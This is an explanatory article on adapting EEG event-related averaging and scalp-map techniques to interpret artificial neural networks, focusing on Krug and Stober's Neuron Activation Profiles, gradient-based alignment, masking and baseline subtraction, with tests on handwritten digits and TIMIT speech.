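# EEG-style activation maps and event-related averaging for artificial neural networks

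## What EEG records and what an artificial network offers instead

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. An artificial neural network is a computer program that passes numbers through many simple calculating units. Training adjusts the connections between the units until the program can do a task such as recognising speech or sorting images. Researchers can present a stimulus to either system and record the response, but so many parts respond at once that the raw record is very hard to read.

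Since 2017 a few researchers, chiefly Valerie Krug and Sebastian Stober in Magdeburg, Germany, have applied two tools of EEG research to artificial networks. The event-related potential (ERP) is an average of many EEG recordings lined up on the same event. The topographic map shows the head from above, with colours for the voltage at each place. In the network version, the units' outputs replace the voltages. *Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Single-Trial EEG Classification* (Sturm, Bach and colleagues, 2016) takes on a different task, explaining a network that is trained on EEG recordings as its input.

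Krug (2024), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*, gives a practical reason for borrowing from EEG analysis. Most methods for explaining a network's decisions mark the parts of the input that mattered. This works for photographs, but few people can read a picture of the frequencies in a sound recording. Comparing the network's responses to different groups of inputs avoids this problem, because a person only needs some idea of which groups should be similar, for example that a spoken "a" is closer to a spoken "e" than to a spoken "t".

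### The EEG signal and its sources

An EEG electrode, a metal disk on the scalp, picks up voltages from the brain (Luck, *Applied Event-Related Potential Data Analysis*, 2022). Most of this voltage comes from the currents that flow when neurons receive signals from other neurons. In the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, many large neurons lie side by side, pointing the same way. When thousands of them are active together, their small electric fields add up to one strong enough for an electrode to detect. A single neuron's field is far too weak, and the fields of neurons that point in opposite directions largely cancel.

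Brain tissue, skull and skin spread the current from neurons before it reaches the electrodes. Each electrode therefore records a mixture of signals from a wide area, and neighbouring electrodes record much the same mixture. Luck estimates that thousands of neural processes are under way at any moment, and the raw EEG contains voltages from all of them.

A voltage is always a difference between two points. EEG equipment usually measures each scalp electrode against one reference electrode, according to lecture notes from the University of Nottingham. The choice of reference is partly a convention. A tutorial for FieldTrip, an EEG analysis package, uses data recorded against an electrode on the left mastoid (the bone behind the ear) and later recalculates all the values against the mean of the left and right mastoids. At each moment, this subtracts the same number from every electrode's value.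 The differences between electrodes don't change, but a site that read +2 microvolts (millionths of a volt, µV) may now read −1.

Much of the EEG record is unrelated to the stimulus. PURSUE's *ERP Averaging Simulation*, a teaching exercise, counts both unrelated brain activity and outside electrical interference as noise. The skin also adds slow voltages, which can drift by hundreds of microvolts over a few minutes, according to LibreTexts' *Exercise Filtering Out Low Frequency Drifts from the EEG*. A typical response to a stimulus measures only a few microvolts, so it is rarely visible in a single trial (one presentation of the stimulus and the recorded response).

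### How an ERP is made

The experimenter presents the same kind of stimulus many times, and the recording equipment stores a marker at each onset. Software then cuts the continuous recording into segments around the markers, for example from 200 milliseconds before each onset to 800 milliseconds after it. The segments are time-locked, meaning that a given position in every segment corresponds to the same time relative to stimulus onset.

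The next step is to subtract the baseline, which in EEG is the mean voltage shortly before the stimulus. The FieldTrip tutorial uses the last 200 milliseconds before the stimulus. The software calculates this mean for each segment and each electrode, then subtracts it from every point. Without this step, slow drifts unrelated to the stimulus would leave one segment tens of microvolts higher than the next.

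Finally, the software averages the segments separately for each electrode and time point, as the online tutorial *Averaging* explains. This reduces an array of trials × electrodes × time points to one of electrodes × time points. Averaging is linear, as a guide to the order of processing steps notes on ERP Info, a training site for the method. Subtracting a baseline from each trial and then averaging therefore gives the same result as averaging first and then subtracting the average baseline. Measuring the height of a peak is not linear, so the average of the single-trial peaks generally differs from the peak of the averaged wave, especially when the peaks occur at different times.

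Baseline subtraction can introduce errors. LibreTexts' *Exercise* on overlapping trials, a chapter of Luck's textbook, describes an experiment with a stimulus every 700 milliseconds. The brain's response to each stimulus includes a slow positive wave, the P3b, which has not yet died away when the next trial's baseline period begins. Subtracting this leftover voltage as if it were background shifts the whole following waveform down. The shift does little harm if it is the same in every condition, but if the P3b before condition A is larger than the one before condition B, the subtraction creates a difference between A and B that was not in the brain's responses to them.

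Luck checks for overlap from the previous stimulus's response in a data set where rare and frequent stimuli appear 1,400 to 1,600 milliseconds apart. He moves the baseline to a period before the previous stimulus, which that response cannot affect. The difference between the rare and frequent conditions remains, so overlap did not cause it. But the measurement becomes less precise because the voltage has more time to drift between the baseline and the response.

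### How noise falls with the number of trials

Suppose the brain's response to the stimulus is s(t), the same on every trial, and trial i adds noise nᵢ(t) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The recording on trial i is then

xᵢ(t) = s(t) + nᵢ(t)

and the average over N trials is

x̄(t) = s(t) + (1/N) · [n₁(t) + n₂(t) + … + n_N(t)].

Averaging leaves the response unchanged. For the noise, the variances of independent quantities add, so the sum in the brackets has the variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The standard deviation of the noise in the average is the square root of that:

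noise after N trials = σ / √N.

If a response is 5 µV and the noise is 20 µV, the noise on a single trial is four times as large as the response. Averaging N trials reduces the noise to 20/√N µV, so it equals the response at 16 trials and falls to 1 µV at 400. The last column of the table assumes one trial every five seconds, the example rate in FieldTrip's *Analysis of ERPs*, slides from a methods course.

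| Trials | Noise left in the average | Response divided by noise | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 µV | 0.25 | 5 seconds |
| 16 | 5 µV | 1 | 80 seconds |
| 100 | 2 µV | 2.5 | about 8 minutes |
| 400 | 1 µV | 5 | about 33 minutes |
| 1,600 | 0.5 µV | 10 | about 2 hours 13 minutes |

Halving the noise requires four times as many trials, a rule that ERP Info's *Chapter 2 Lecture Notes* also give. Comparing two conditions requires even more. An hour at this rate, without breaks, yields 720 trials, or 360 per condition if they are split evenly. Each average then has noise of about 1.1 µV. The two variances add, so the difference between the averages has noise of 20 × √(1/360 + 1/360), or about 1.5 µV.

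Measured values lie in the same range. For one participant, LibreTexts' *Exercise* on data quality estimates the error in the average voltage within 100-millisecond windows. The median error over electrodes, conditions and windows was about 1.0 µV. The smallest, 0.17 µV, was at an electrode on the back of the head during the baseline period, and the largest, 3.6 µV, was at an electrode on the right front of the head 600 to 700 milliseconds after the stimulus.

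That right frontal electrode also showed a false effect. Participants read one word and then a second word that was either related or unrelated to it. The averages for the first word differed between the two conditions from the moment it appeared. Participants had not yet seen the second word, so the difference could only be noise. Data quality also varies between people and between tasks, so a fixed number of trials does not guarantee a fixed precision. *Variations in ERP data quality across paradigms, participants, and scoring procedures* (Zhang and Luck, 2023) measures this variation.

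### What the averaging assumes

The derivation above holds only if the response and its delay after the stimulus are the same on every trial, and the noise on each trial is independent of the response and of the noise on other trials. Real recordings violate all of these conditions to some degree.

Variation in timing between trials affects the average most for fast waves. Suppose a stimulus sets off a wave that repeats ten times a second, and on half the trials the wave starts 50 milliseconds late. That delay is half a cycle, so the peaks in one half of the trials line up with the troughs in the other half, and the average is flat wherever both are present, even though every trial contained a strong response. FieldTrip's slides call this induced activity and recommend methods that measure the strength of each frequency instead of averaging the raw voltage. Averaging preserves slower waves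 better when timing varies, but they come out lower and broader than they were on any one trial.

When noise is correlated across trials, averaging more trials can reduce it only to a certain level. If the noise on any two trials has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is σ²/N + (1 − 1/N)ρσ², which approaches ρσ² as the number of trials N grows. With noise of 20 µV and a correlation of only 0.01, the remaining noise never drops below 2 µV, and 400 trials leave about 2.2 µV, where the formula for independent noise gives 1 µV. Leftover activity from the previous trial can have this effect when stimuli come at a regular pace.

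Some researchers reject the assumption that the response is constant. The preprint *Variability of Single Trial ERP Measures Within a Session is Systematic* measures several peaks in each single trial from 70 adults who performed a rapid-response task twice, and reports that the responses change in an orderly way over a session. If that is right, some of what averaging removes as noise is a real change in the brain's response. The average is still correct as a mean, but it may not match the response in any single trial.

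### Components, with the N400 as an example

An averaged waveform has a series of peaks and troughs. ERP researchers divide it into components, which are contributions they attribute to particular neural processes. They identify a component by its direction (positive or negative), timing, distribution over the scalp and the experimental changes that make it larger or smaller. Kappenman, Farrens and colleagues have published ready-made experiments for seven widely used components, together with data from 40 young adults.

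The N400, one of the seven, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word or another meaningful stimulus. It is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before. In the word-pair experiment above, the second word produces a larger N400 after an unrelated first word than after a related one. In *Diseño del experimento N400*, Luck isolates this effect by subtracting the average for related words from the average for unrelated words at each time point. Activity common to both conditions, such as the response to letters appearing on a screen, cancels out. The resulting difference wave departs from zero at about 200 milliseconds, and Luck concludes that the brain has determined by then whether the two words are related.

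The conclusion gives the latest time by which the brain distinguished the two kinds of word, but the brain may have done so earlier. EEG does not record neurons whose electric fields cancel before reaching the scalp, so a flat difference wave before 200 milliseconds does not show that the brain was treating the two kinds of word alike.

A single peak can also combine several components, because processes overlap in time and an electrode records only their sum. A smaller positive peak may mean that a positive component has weakened or that an overlapping negative one has grown. Woodman (2010), in an introduction to ERP studies, reports that many manuscripts run into serious trouble in peer review because their waveforms have no single clear interpretation. Researchers therefore justified the name "N400" with a long series of experiments that varied meaning and tracked changes in the wave,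 rather than with a single averaged waveform.

### How a scalp map is drawn

To draw a topographic map, the analyst picks a moment or short window in the averaged data and takes one voltage from each electrode. The cap holds the electrodes at specified positions. The software projects these positions onto a disc that represents the head from above, colours each one by its voltage, and interpolates between them.

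A simple form of interpolation is a weighted average that gives nearer electrodes more weight, for example one divided by the square of the distance. For a point 1 centimetre from an electrode that reads 4 µV and 3 centimetres from one that reads −2 µV, the weights are 1 and 1/9, and the estimated value is (4 − 2/9) / (1 + 1/9) = 3.4 µV. EEG software more often fits a smooth surface through all the electrodes, but the colours between electrodes are still estimates.

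The estimates between electrodes are reasonable because the skull smooths the voltage, so the true value between two nearby electrodes is usually close to their readings. An extra electrode at that spot could confirm it. The map does not show where in the brain the activity arose, since many arrangements of sources inside the head can produce the same voltages on the scalp. Changing the reference electrode also shifts all the colours together.

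### Units, layers and feature maps

An artificial network arranges its units in layers. Each unit takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a fixed function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For unit j with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on,

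aⱼ = f(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + bⱼ).

The first layer receives the input, for instance the 784 brightness values of a 28 × 28 pixel picture of a handwritten digit. The last layer produces the answer, such as one score for each digit. Training sets the weights and biases, which normally stay fixed when researchers examine the finished network.

In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter moves across the input and makes the same calculation at each position. The resulting grid of activations is a feature map. A 3 × 3 filter that stays within a 28 × 28 image fits in 26 × 26 positions, so its feature map contains 676 activations. A layer with 32 filters has 32 feature maps, and analyses often treat a whole feature map as one unit.

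*Gradient-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profiles for Comprehensive Introspection of Convolutional Speech Recognition Models* (Krug and Stober, 2020) examines a speech recogniser with 11 convolutional layers that turns sound, divided into 128 frequency bands, into letters. Its filters move only along the time axis, so each feature map is a row of activations in time order. This row is the network's closest equivalent to the time course of an EEG electrode. A network that classifies still images has no such time course, because it produces a single set of activations for each image.

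### Exact readings, repeatable responses and arbitrary order

Anyone who can run the network on their own computer can read every activation exactly. Unlike EEG signals, the values have no blurring from the skull or drift from the skin, and measuring them requires no reference electrode. Companies that offer a model only through a website usually return its answers but not its activations.

The same input also normally gives the same activations. Some networks switch off random units during training, but this is normally turned off afterwards. Chatbots that pick their next word partly at random do so after the network has calculated its scores, so a fixed text still produces fixed activations. Parallel hardware can cause small rounding differences. Repeating one input 400 times would therefore tell a researcher almost nothing new. Krug and Stober state that, because the responses are deterministic,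 their averaging removes variation in the data, such as differences in how speakers pronounce the same speech sound.

A unit's position in an artificial network is less informative than an electrode's position on the scalp, because the order of units within an inner layer carries no information. Suppose one unit outputs 3 and its neighbour outputs 5, and a unit in the next layer multiplies these by 2 and −1 and adds the results to get 6 − 5 = 1. If the two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the sum becomes −5 + 6, which is still 1.

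In general, the units of an inner layer can be reordered, along with their weights and biases, without changing the network's output. Suppose the inner layer calculates h = f(W₁x + b₁) and the next layer calculates y = W₂h + b₂, where W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights and f acts on each unit separately. A permutation matrix P reorders the entries of a list, and its transpose Pᵀ restores the original order, so PᵀP changes nothing. If we replace W₁ with PW₁, b₁ with Pb₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, the inner layer produces Ph and the next layer calculates W₂PᵀPh + b₂, which equals the original y for every input. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ such orderings.

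This freedom to reorder units does not extend to input pixels or output scores, which have fixed meanings. In a convolutional layer, whole feature maps can swap places, but the positions inside a map correspond to places in the picture or moments in the recording. Where a network adds the outputs of several layers, those layers must share one ordering.

EEG electrodes are neighbours because of where they sit on the head, and the scalp between them has a voltage even where nobody measures it. Adjacent units in an inner layer are neighbours only in the computer's memory, and there is no activation between them to estimate. Colouring the units in their stored order and interpolating between them would produce a picture that looked like a scalp map, but the shapes of its patches would depend on an arbitrary numbering.

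## Aligning and averaging activations over a group of inputs

A network's responses to related inputs, such as recordings of one speech sound by many speakers, are simple to average once they are lined up in time. Lining them up is harder because a recorded sentence has no marker that shows when each sound occurs.

### The group average

Let A(x) stand for all the activations in one layer when the network processes input x. For a group G of N inputs, Krug defines the average

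NAP(G) = (1/N) · [A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(x_N)]

and calls it a Neuron Activation Profile (NAP). Each unit has its own average, and in a convolutional layer so does each position in each feature map. The profile of a layer with 256 feature maps of 80 positions therefore contains 20,480 numbers.

Suppose a unit outputs 2, 3 and 7 for three recordings of the vowel "a". Its value in the profile is the mean, 4, which omits the deviations of −2, −1 and +3. In an ERP, such deviations are mostly noise, but in a network each one is a response to something in that recording, perhaps the speaker's pitch or the neighbouring sounds. Averaging therefore discards information about the network to show what its responses to the group have in common.

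If the group contains every input of interest, the average has no sampling error, even if there are only ten inputs. The average is uncertain when it is used as an estimate for a larger set, such as when ten recordings are used to represent all the ways people say "a".

Researchers most often group inputs by their correct label or by the network's answer. Groups can also overlap, such as all dogs and each breed of dog, and they need not match the network's possible answers. Krug and Stober, for example, used a network that outputs letters but grouped its activations by phoneme, a distinct speech sound of a language. Their recordings had text but no phoneme labels, so they generated the labels with a second model that translates spelling into sounds. An input goes into the wrong group when that model is wrong or a speaker departs from the dictionary pronunciation.

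### From spoken words to activation profiles

The first version, in 2017, averaged a speech recogniser's activations for particular spoken words. It used the network's predictions to locate each sound. According to Krug, this failed because the offset between the predictions and the sounds varied irregularly.

Krug and Stober (2018), in *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, looked for a better way to align the recordings. Their network takes a spectrogram as input, which is a table of sound intensity at each frequency and moment. Each predicted letter depends on a window of 206 time steps and 128 frequency bands. For each letter from "a" to "z", they collected the windows that produced that prediction, aligned them, averaged them and subtracted the average over all letters. They called this normalized averaging of aligned inputs (NAvAI).

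The averages showed letter-specific patterns only after alignment. The average for "a" then had two bands of high intensity, at about 700 and 2,700 hertz. Such bands, called formants, are typical of vowels. The average for "t" showed a short burst across all frequencies, as expected of a plosive, a consonant made by releasing blocked air.

These averages describe only the inputs. Krug's *Neuron Activation Profiles for Interpreting Convolutional Speech Recognition Models*, also from 2018, extended the method to the network's inner layers. It sorted the values of each feature map along the time axis, which made the profiles independent of time and removed the need for alignment. The rows (0, 5, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 5) both become (0, 0, 1, 5). The result still shows how strongly a feature map responds, but not when it responds or whether its activation rises or falls.

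To keep the timing, Krug and Stober returned to alignment in 2020 and added a mask that weakens activations with little influence on the prediction. They named the result a Gradient-adjusted Neuron Activation Profile (GradNAP). *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* (Krug, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues, 2021) uses the name Saliency-Adjusted Neuron Activation Profile (SNAP) and tests the alignment separately for each phoneme. Krug's 2024 thesis calls all these versions NAPs and treats alignment, masking and subtraction of an average as optional steps.

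### How the alignment works

The method uses the network itself to find the important part of each input. It assumes that the position with the most influence on the network's answer contains the feature of interest. Krug describes the following procedure for one input and one layer:

1. The program runs the network and stores the layer's activations and the score of the winning output.
2. It calculates the gradient of the winning score with respect to each activation, S(x) = ∂(winning score) / ∂A(x). A gradient of 3 means that raising the activation by 0.01 would raise the score by about 0.03.
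3. It drops the minus signs, because an activation that lowers the score also matters, and averages the results over all feature maps at each position. This gives one saliency value per position. The program can also smooth these values, since gradients often jump between neighbouring positions.
4. It finds the position with the highest saliency.
5. It shifts the activations until this position is at the centre, crops whatever passes the edge, and fills the gap on the other side with zeros. The gradients move by the same amount.

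For example, a row of seven activations, (0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0, 3), might have its highest saliency at the third position. Moving the row one step to the right puts that position at the centre, which is fourth. The row becomes (0, 0, 2, 5, 1, 0, 0), and the final 3 is lost.

For speech, the shift applies only to time, because moving a sound up or down in frequency would change what it is. For pictures, it applies to height and width. Shifting across feature maps would mix up the units, so Krug advises against it.

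The zeros at the edges pull the average towards zero there. In the speech spectrograms, zero represents average intensity, so the padding looks like ordinary sound rather than silence.

The procedure aligns each picture using the network's answer, even when that answer is wrong. If the network classifies a "4" as a "9", the program aligns the picture on whatever made it look like a "9". The picture may then be out of line with the other fours in a group based on correct labels.

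### Choosing the position

In 2018, Krug and Stober compared three ways of finding the important position: the largest positive gradient, the most negative gradient, and layer-wise relevance propagation. When a network is almost certain of a letter, the letter's probability can hardly rise further, so positive gradients are small. The most negative gradient shows where increasing the input would reduce the certainty most. It gave slightly sharper averages than the largest positive gradient, although the researchers judged this by eye. The thesis uses gradients of both signs and takes them from the raw score, before it is converted to a probability that levels off near 100%.

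Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the winning score and divides it among the units of the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer down to the input. The positions it selected were often far from the middle of the window, and the averages were spread out in time. The formants of "a" were still visible in the averages, but the burst of "t" was not. Krug and Stober had changed the propagation rule to handle negative inputs and a rescaling step in their network, so their result may not apply to the standard rule.

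For GradNAP, Krug and Stober multiplied the absolute gradient by the activation because a prediction can be very sensitive to a unit that is currently inactive. They then aligned each inner layer on the largest product. For the spectrogram, they used only the gradient, since a value of zero in it does not mean that a frequency is absent.

Aligning inputs on positions chosen partly by activation can create a peak in the average. Suppose each of many inputs produces seven independent random activations, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without alignment, every position averages 0.5. Centring each set on its largest value before averaging raises the average at the centre to 0.875, although the activations contain no pattern.

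In the GradNAP results, the responses to "t" and to the vowel in "cat" were concentrated near the centre, and Krug and Stober inferred that the network uses the sound itself rather than the sounds around it. The alignment would produce some of this concentration in any case. Subtracting the average over all inputs removes the part of the peak that all groups share, but not differences in peak size between groups. Aligning on the gradient alone is safer, though gradients and activations may also be related.

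### Masking activations with little influence on the answer

A unit can respond strongly to a group and still have little influence on the network's answer. The mask reduces the values of such units. First, the program averages the absolute gradients over the N inputs of the group:

S̄(G) = (1/N) · [|S(x₁)| + |S(x₂)| + … + |S(x_N)|].

It then rescales these averages so that they run from 0 to 1 across the layer, and multiplies each value of the profile by its mask value:

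M(G) = (S̄(G) − min S̄(G)) / (max S̄(G) − min S̄(G))

masked NAP(G) = M(G) · NAP(G).

Suppose three units have average activations of 6, 4 and 1, and average absolute gradients of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their mask values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the masked profile is 0, 2 and 1, with the most active unit reduced to zero.

In the input profile for "t", the earlier NAvAI average showed a pattern across the whole window. The mask in Krug and Stober's GradNAP usefully limited this to the part near the burst.

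However, the rescaling can exaggerate small differences. Gradients of 0.490, 0.495 and 0.500 would give the same mask of 0, 0.5 and 1, although all three units have almost equal influence. A single very large gradient has the opposite effect, pushing the mask values of nearly all other units towards zero. A unit with a masked value of zero therefore had the smallest average gradient in its layer, but it may still have influenced the output.

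Multiplying a unit's average activation by its average gradient can give a different result from averaging their product over the inputs. For example, a unit might have an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0 for half the group, and an activation of 0 and a gradient of 2 for the other half. Both averages are 1, so their product is 1. But the average of the products is 0, because no input makes the unit both active and influential.

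### A test with digits at random positions

Krug tested the alignment on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits in 28 × 28 pixel images. Krug placed each digit at a random position in an empty 56 × 56 pixel image, which allows 29 × 29 = 841 positions, trained a small convolutional network on the new images, and compared input averages with and without alignment. Input averages make the alignment easy to check because anyone can see whether they resemble the digit.

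Without alignment, none of the ten averages was recognisable because the strokes fell in different places and blurred together. Subtracting the average over all digits did not help. With alignment, the round shape of "0" and the single stroke of "1" appeared in the plain averages. The "3" and "4" still looked like dark spots, but became recognisable after the subtraction.

Some digits were off-center in the aligned pictures. For example, the average "2" was lined up on its bottom right, where the horizontal stroke ends. The average still stays sharp as long as the same feature is in the same place each time.

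The "7" did not meet this condition because the program centred some sevens on the lower end of the diagonal stroke and others near the corner where the two strokes meet. The average contained two faint, overlapping sevens and did not match any of the sevens people had written.

The "9" was not recognisable at all. Krug considers two explanations but did not test either. People may write nines so differently that the network uses many different features to identify them. Or, as Krug thinks more likely, the network may have learned to recognise the digits 0 to 8 and label everything else "9", which would leave no typical feature of a nine to align.

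These failures are easy to spot with pictures of digits, but they would be much harder to notice in an inner layer because nobody knows in advance what the average should look like.

### A test with speech sounds

Speech allows a more exact test when people have marked the start and end of each sound. TIMIT, a collection of spoken English sentences, is marked this way with about 60 phoneme labels. Krug trained two networks, with 6 and 12 layers, to output phonemes from these recordings. For each prediction, Krug checked whether the predicted phoneme matched the marking at the aligned position.

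In 6.4% of the windows, the predicted phoneme did not occur, so no alignment could have scored above 93.6%. In the table, an error is a phoneme that one would have to insert, delete or replace to correct the network's output.

| Measure | 6-layer network | 12-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per training recording | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Errors per test recording | 15.13 | 15.80 |
| Predicted phoneme at centre of window before alignment | 3.7% | 3.6% |
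| Predicted phoneme at centre after alignment | 59.3% | 38.8% |
| Predicted phoneme within 16 milliseconds of centre after alignment | 80.3% | 58.6% |
| Average distance from the phoneme | 26 milliseconds | 37 milliseconds |
| Phonemes with exact alignment in most cases | 44 | 25 |

The rise from 3.7% to 59.3% shows that the method finds most of the sounds, but it overstates how much alignment improves the average. Krug's pictures of the input averages suggest that the phonemes were already aligned with each other before the procedure, but not at the centre. If every "t" occurs 200 milliseconds before the centre, the average "t" is sharp even though the score at the centre is zero. For the 12-layer network, alignment moved the patterns without changing their shape.

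A network that outputs letters gained more from alignment. Its input averages for "a" and "t" looked almost the same before alignment and were clearly different afterwards. Krug could not calculate a comparable score for this network, because English letters do not correspond to single phonemes. But the markings show an improvement for "b": the sound "b", or the silence just before it, was very rarely at the centre of the windows before alignment and was at the centre of most windows afterwards.

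### Why the deeper network aligned less well

Krug attributes the lower scores of the 12-layer network to overfitting, in which a network memorises details of its training examples instead of learning features that also occur in new ones. The error rates fit this explanation, since the 12-layer network made fewer errors on the training recordings and more on the test recordings. If the network recognises a particular recording by some incidental detail, its gradient may be highest at that detail instead of at the phoneme. The alignment would then correctly locate what the network relies on, but miss the phoneme that the average is meant to capture.

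The evidence for this is limited. The 12-layer network made only about 4% more errors on the test recordings, and the 6-layer network was also badly overfitted, going from 0.59 errors per recording in training to 15.13 in the test. The networks also differ in how much sound they can use for each prediction. Based on the filter sizes, the 12-layer network can use 206 time steps, or about 1.6 seconds, and the 6-layer network can use 96, or about 0.8 seconds. A longer window contains more places where the gradient could be highest. Training several networks with the same window but different amounts of overfitting could separate the two explanations.

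The results for single phonemes are also inconclusive. In the 12-layer network, six of the seven phonemes with the largest distances were closures, the short silences before "p", "t", "k", "b", "d" and "g". A closure contains little sound, so the network might recognise it from the plosive that follows. Krug checked which phonemes the alignment had selected instead, but found neither this pattern nor any other that made sense.

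Given these results, Krug recommends using data that are already aligned or aligning the data based on knowledge about them, and using the gradient method only when neither is possible. Recordings with marked phonemes, such as those in TIMIT, do not need the gradient method because the markings can serve as the time-locking events.

### How many inputs an average needs

Processing every input in a large collection takes a lot of computing, particularly when each one also requires gradients. Krug therefore tested whether a random part of a group gives nearly the same average as the whole. MNIST has about 6,000 training pictures of each digit. For the "0", the input averages led to these results by eye:

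- When all digits were in the middle of the picture, about 1% of the examples, or 60 pictures, gave an average that looked the same as the full one.
- For digits at random positions with alignment, 1.8% came close, and at 10% the difference was no longer visible.
- Without alignment, only the largest subset, 56.2%, looked similar to the full average.

The last figure partly reflects how Krug coloured the pictures. Each set of averages had its own colour scale, from its smallest value to its largest. Unaligned averages are nearly uniform, so this scale made small random differences look large. Krug also measured the differences directly, with 100 random subsets of each size. Aligned digits still gave better results than unaligned ones, but the gap was smaller than the pictures suggested. But the error relative to the size of the values in the average was still much larger for unaligned digits.

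Sampling theory explains why the necessary number depends on the variation within the group. If a unit's activations have a standard deviation of σ in a group of N inputs, the average of a random subset of n inputs has a typical error of

error = (σ / √n) · √((N − n) / (N − 1)).

The average of 60 out of 6,000 pictures has a standard error of 0.13σ, and the average of 600 has one of 0.04σ. When the pictures are at random positions, σ is larger relative to the faint pattern in their average, so more pictures are needed to reveal it.

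The formula also shows that the error depends more on the number of inputs than on their share of the group. A sample of 100 has an error of 0.096σ in a group of 1,238, and 0.100σ in a group of 23,556. In TIMIT, where the phoneme groups ranged from 99 to 23,556 examples, Krug found that most phonemes needed a similar number of examples whatever the size of the group, and suggests using the same fixed number for each. Groups with higher variance did not clearly need more, but the variances were too similar to test this well.

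A random subset may miss rare kinds of input, such as an unusual pronunciation. Krug considers this acceptable because rare inputs hardly affect the full average. For the same reason, the full average is a poor way to find out how a network handles rare inputs.

### What an average hides

Three units can have the same average and behave very differently:

| Unit | Activation across the group | Mean | Standard deviation |
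|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 for half the inputs, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 for every input | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 10 for one input in twenty, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 2.2 |

All three units would have the same value in a profile, even though unit A never outputs 0.5 and unit C outputs zero for 95% of the group. These differences affect later layers. Suppose a unit in the next layer subtracts 0.7 from its input and replaces negative results with zero. It outputs 0.3 for half the group if its input is unit A, but always outputs zero if its input is unit B.

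Krug and Stober's speech averages contain milder cases of the same problem. The formants in these averages covered a wider range of frequencies than expected, probably because formant frequencies differ between speakers. The average for the letter "a" most closely resembled the vowel in "cat", which suggests that most examples of the letter had that pronunciation, so the average shows little of the less common ones.

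A simple precaution is to report the standard deviation of each unit along with its mean. The program only has to add up the squared activations as well, and

variance = mean of the squares − square of the mean.

This separates units A, B and C but does not show whether units are active together. Suppose two units each output 1 for half the group and 0 for the rest. Each has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, whether they respond to the same half or to opposite halves. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the two units' activations input by input.

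### Dividing a group into smaller ones

High variance alone shows only that a group is mixed. Dividing the group can show why. If unit A is active for one pronunciation of a letter and inactive for another, its averages for the two pronunciations will be 1 and 0. In general, the variance of the whole group equals the average variance within the subgroups plus the variance between their means. For unit A, all of the variance is between the subgroup means.

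Krug describes several ways to form subgroups. Researchers can divide a broad class using extra labels, such as a dog's breed. They can also separate correct answers from mistakes and group the mistakes by type, for example by putting all fours that the network misclassified as nines in one group. To answer a narrow question, they can pick a few inputs by hand.

A clustering program can group similar inputs without labels, but it needs a measure of similarity. Comparing the inputs directly works poorly because two pictures of the same thing can have very different pixel values. Comparing activations works better if the network has learned useful distinctions, but choosing a layer is difficult because early layers represent simple patterns, while late ones may represent all inputs in a class in nearly the same way. Clusters based on activations will differ in their average activations by construction,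 so this difference is not independent evidence that the subgroups are real.

In a small group, individual deviations cancel less completely, so the average is less stable and can look strong by chance. In one experiment, Krug grouped digits by predicted class, ten levels of the network's confidence, and whether the answer was correct, which allows up to 200 groups. Activations were generally stronger when the network was more confident. A group of low-confidence sevens was an exception, which Krug attributes to its small number of examples.

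Krug had no measure of whether a group is suitable for averaging, and recommends choosing only groups whose members should share features. In a group of musical instrument pictures, for example, violins and drums have so little in common that the group's average may represent neither.

### Comparison with variable timing in ERPs

Imperfect alignment has the same effect on a network's average as variable response times have on an ERP. If a response has the shape of a bell curve with a width (standard deviation) of w, and its timing varies with a standard deviation of τ, the average is again a bell curve if the timing errors follow one too. It is wider and lower:

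width of the average = √(w² + τ²)

height of the average = original height · w / √(w² + τ²).

With a timing error of 25 milliseconds, close to the average distance for the 6-layer network, a long vowel response 60 milliseconds wide keeps 92% of its height in the average, while a short burst 10 milliseconds wide keeps only 37%. This could explain why the burst of "t" vanished with layer-wise relevance propagation while the formants of "a" remained.

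In an EEG experiment, responses are misaligned because the brain's delay varies, even though the researcher knows when the stimulus appeared. In a convolutional network, the response to a sound always occurs at a fixed place relative to the sound, but responses can be misaligned because the researcher doesn't know where in the recording the sound is. Noise makes it difficult to correct the timing of single EEG trials, whereas a researcher can inspect a network's response to a single input to check whether the alignment program has centred it on the right feature.

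Unequal alignment is a particular problem when comparing groups. If the program aligns vowels well and closures badly, the average profile for closures will be weaker and broader even if the network responds just as strongly to both. Before interpreting such a difference, researchers would have to compare the heights of the individual responses, or how widely their peaks are scattered within each group.

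## Subtracting a baseline

Some units respond strongly to almost every input, so they stand out in every group average, but their averages show little about any particular group. Krug therefore subtracts a baseline, each unit's reference activity, from the group averages. The result, a normalized profile, is positive where a unit's average response to the group is above its baseline and negative where it is below.

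To demonstrate the effect, Krug altered a small network for handwritten digits so that 20 of its units were highly active for all ten digits. In the plain averages, these units looked much the same for every digit. Subtracting the baseline showed that they were less active for "4" and "9" and more active for "3" and "5".

An active unit can have a normalized value of zero. For example, a unit that outputs 5 for every group and one that outputs 0 for every group both have a normalized value of zero.

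### Three kinds of baseline

In an ERP, the baseline is the mean of the K voltages recorded shortly before the stimulus, at times t₁ to t_K:

corrected x(t) = x(t) − (1/K) · [x(t₁) + x(t₂) + … + x(t_K)].

For networks, Krug gives two formulas. One subtracts the mean over all n inputs in the data set:

normalized NAP(G) = NAP(G) − (1/n) · [A(x₁) + A(x₂) + … + A(xₙ)].

The other subtracts the unweighted mean of the m group averages:

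normalized NAP(G) = NAP(G) − (1/m) · [NAP(G₁) + NAP(G₂) + … + NAP(Gₘ)].

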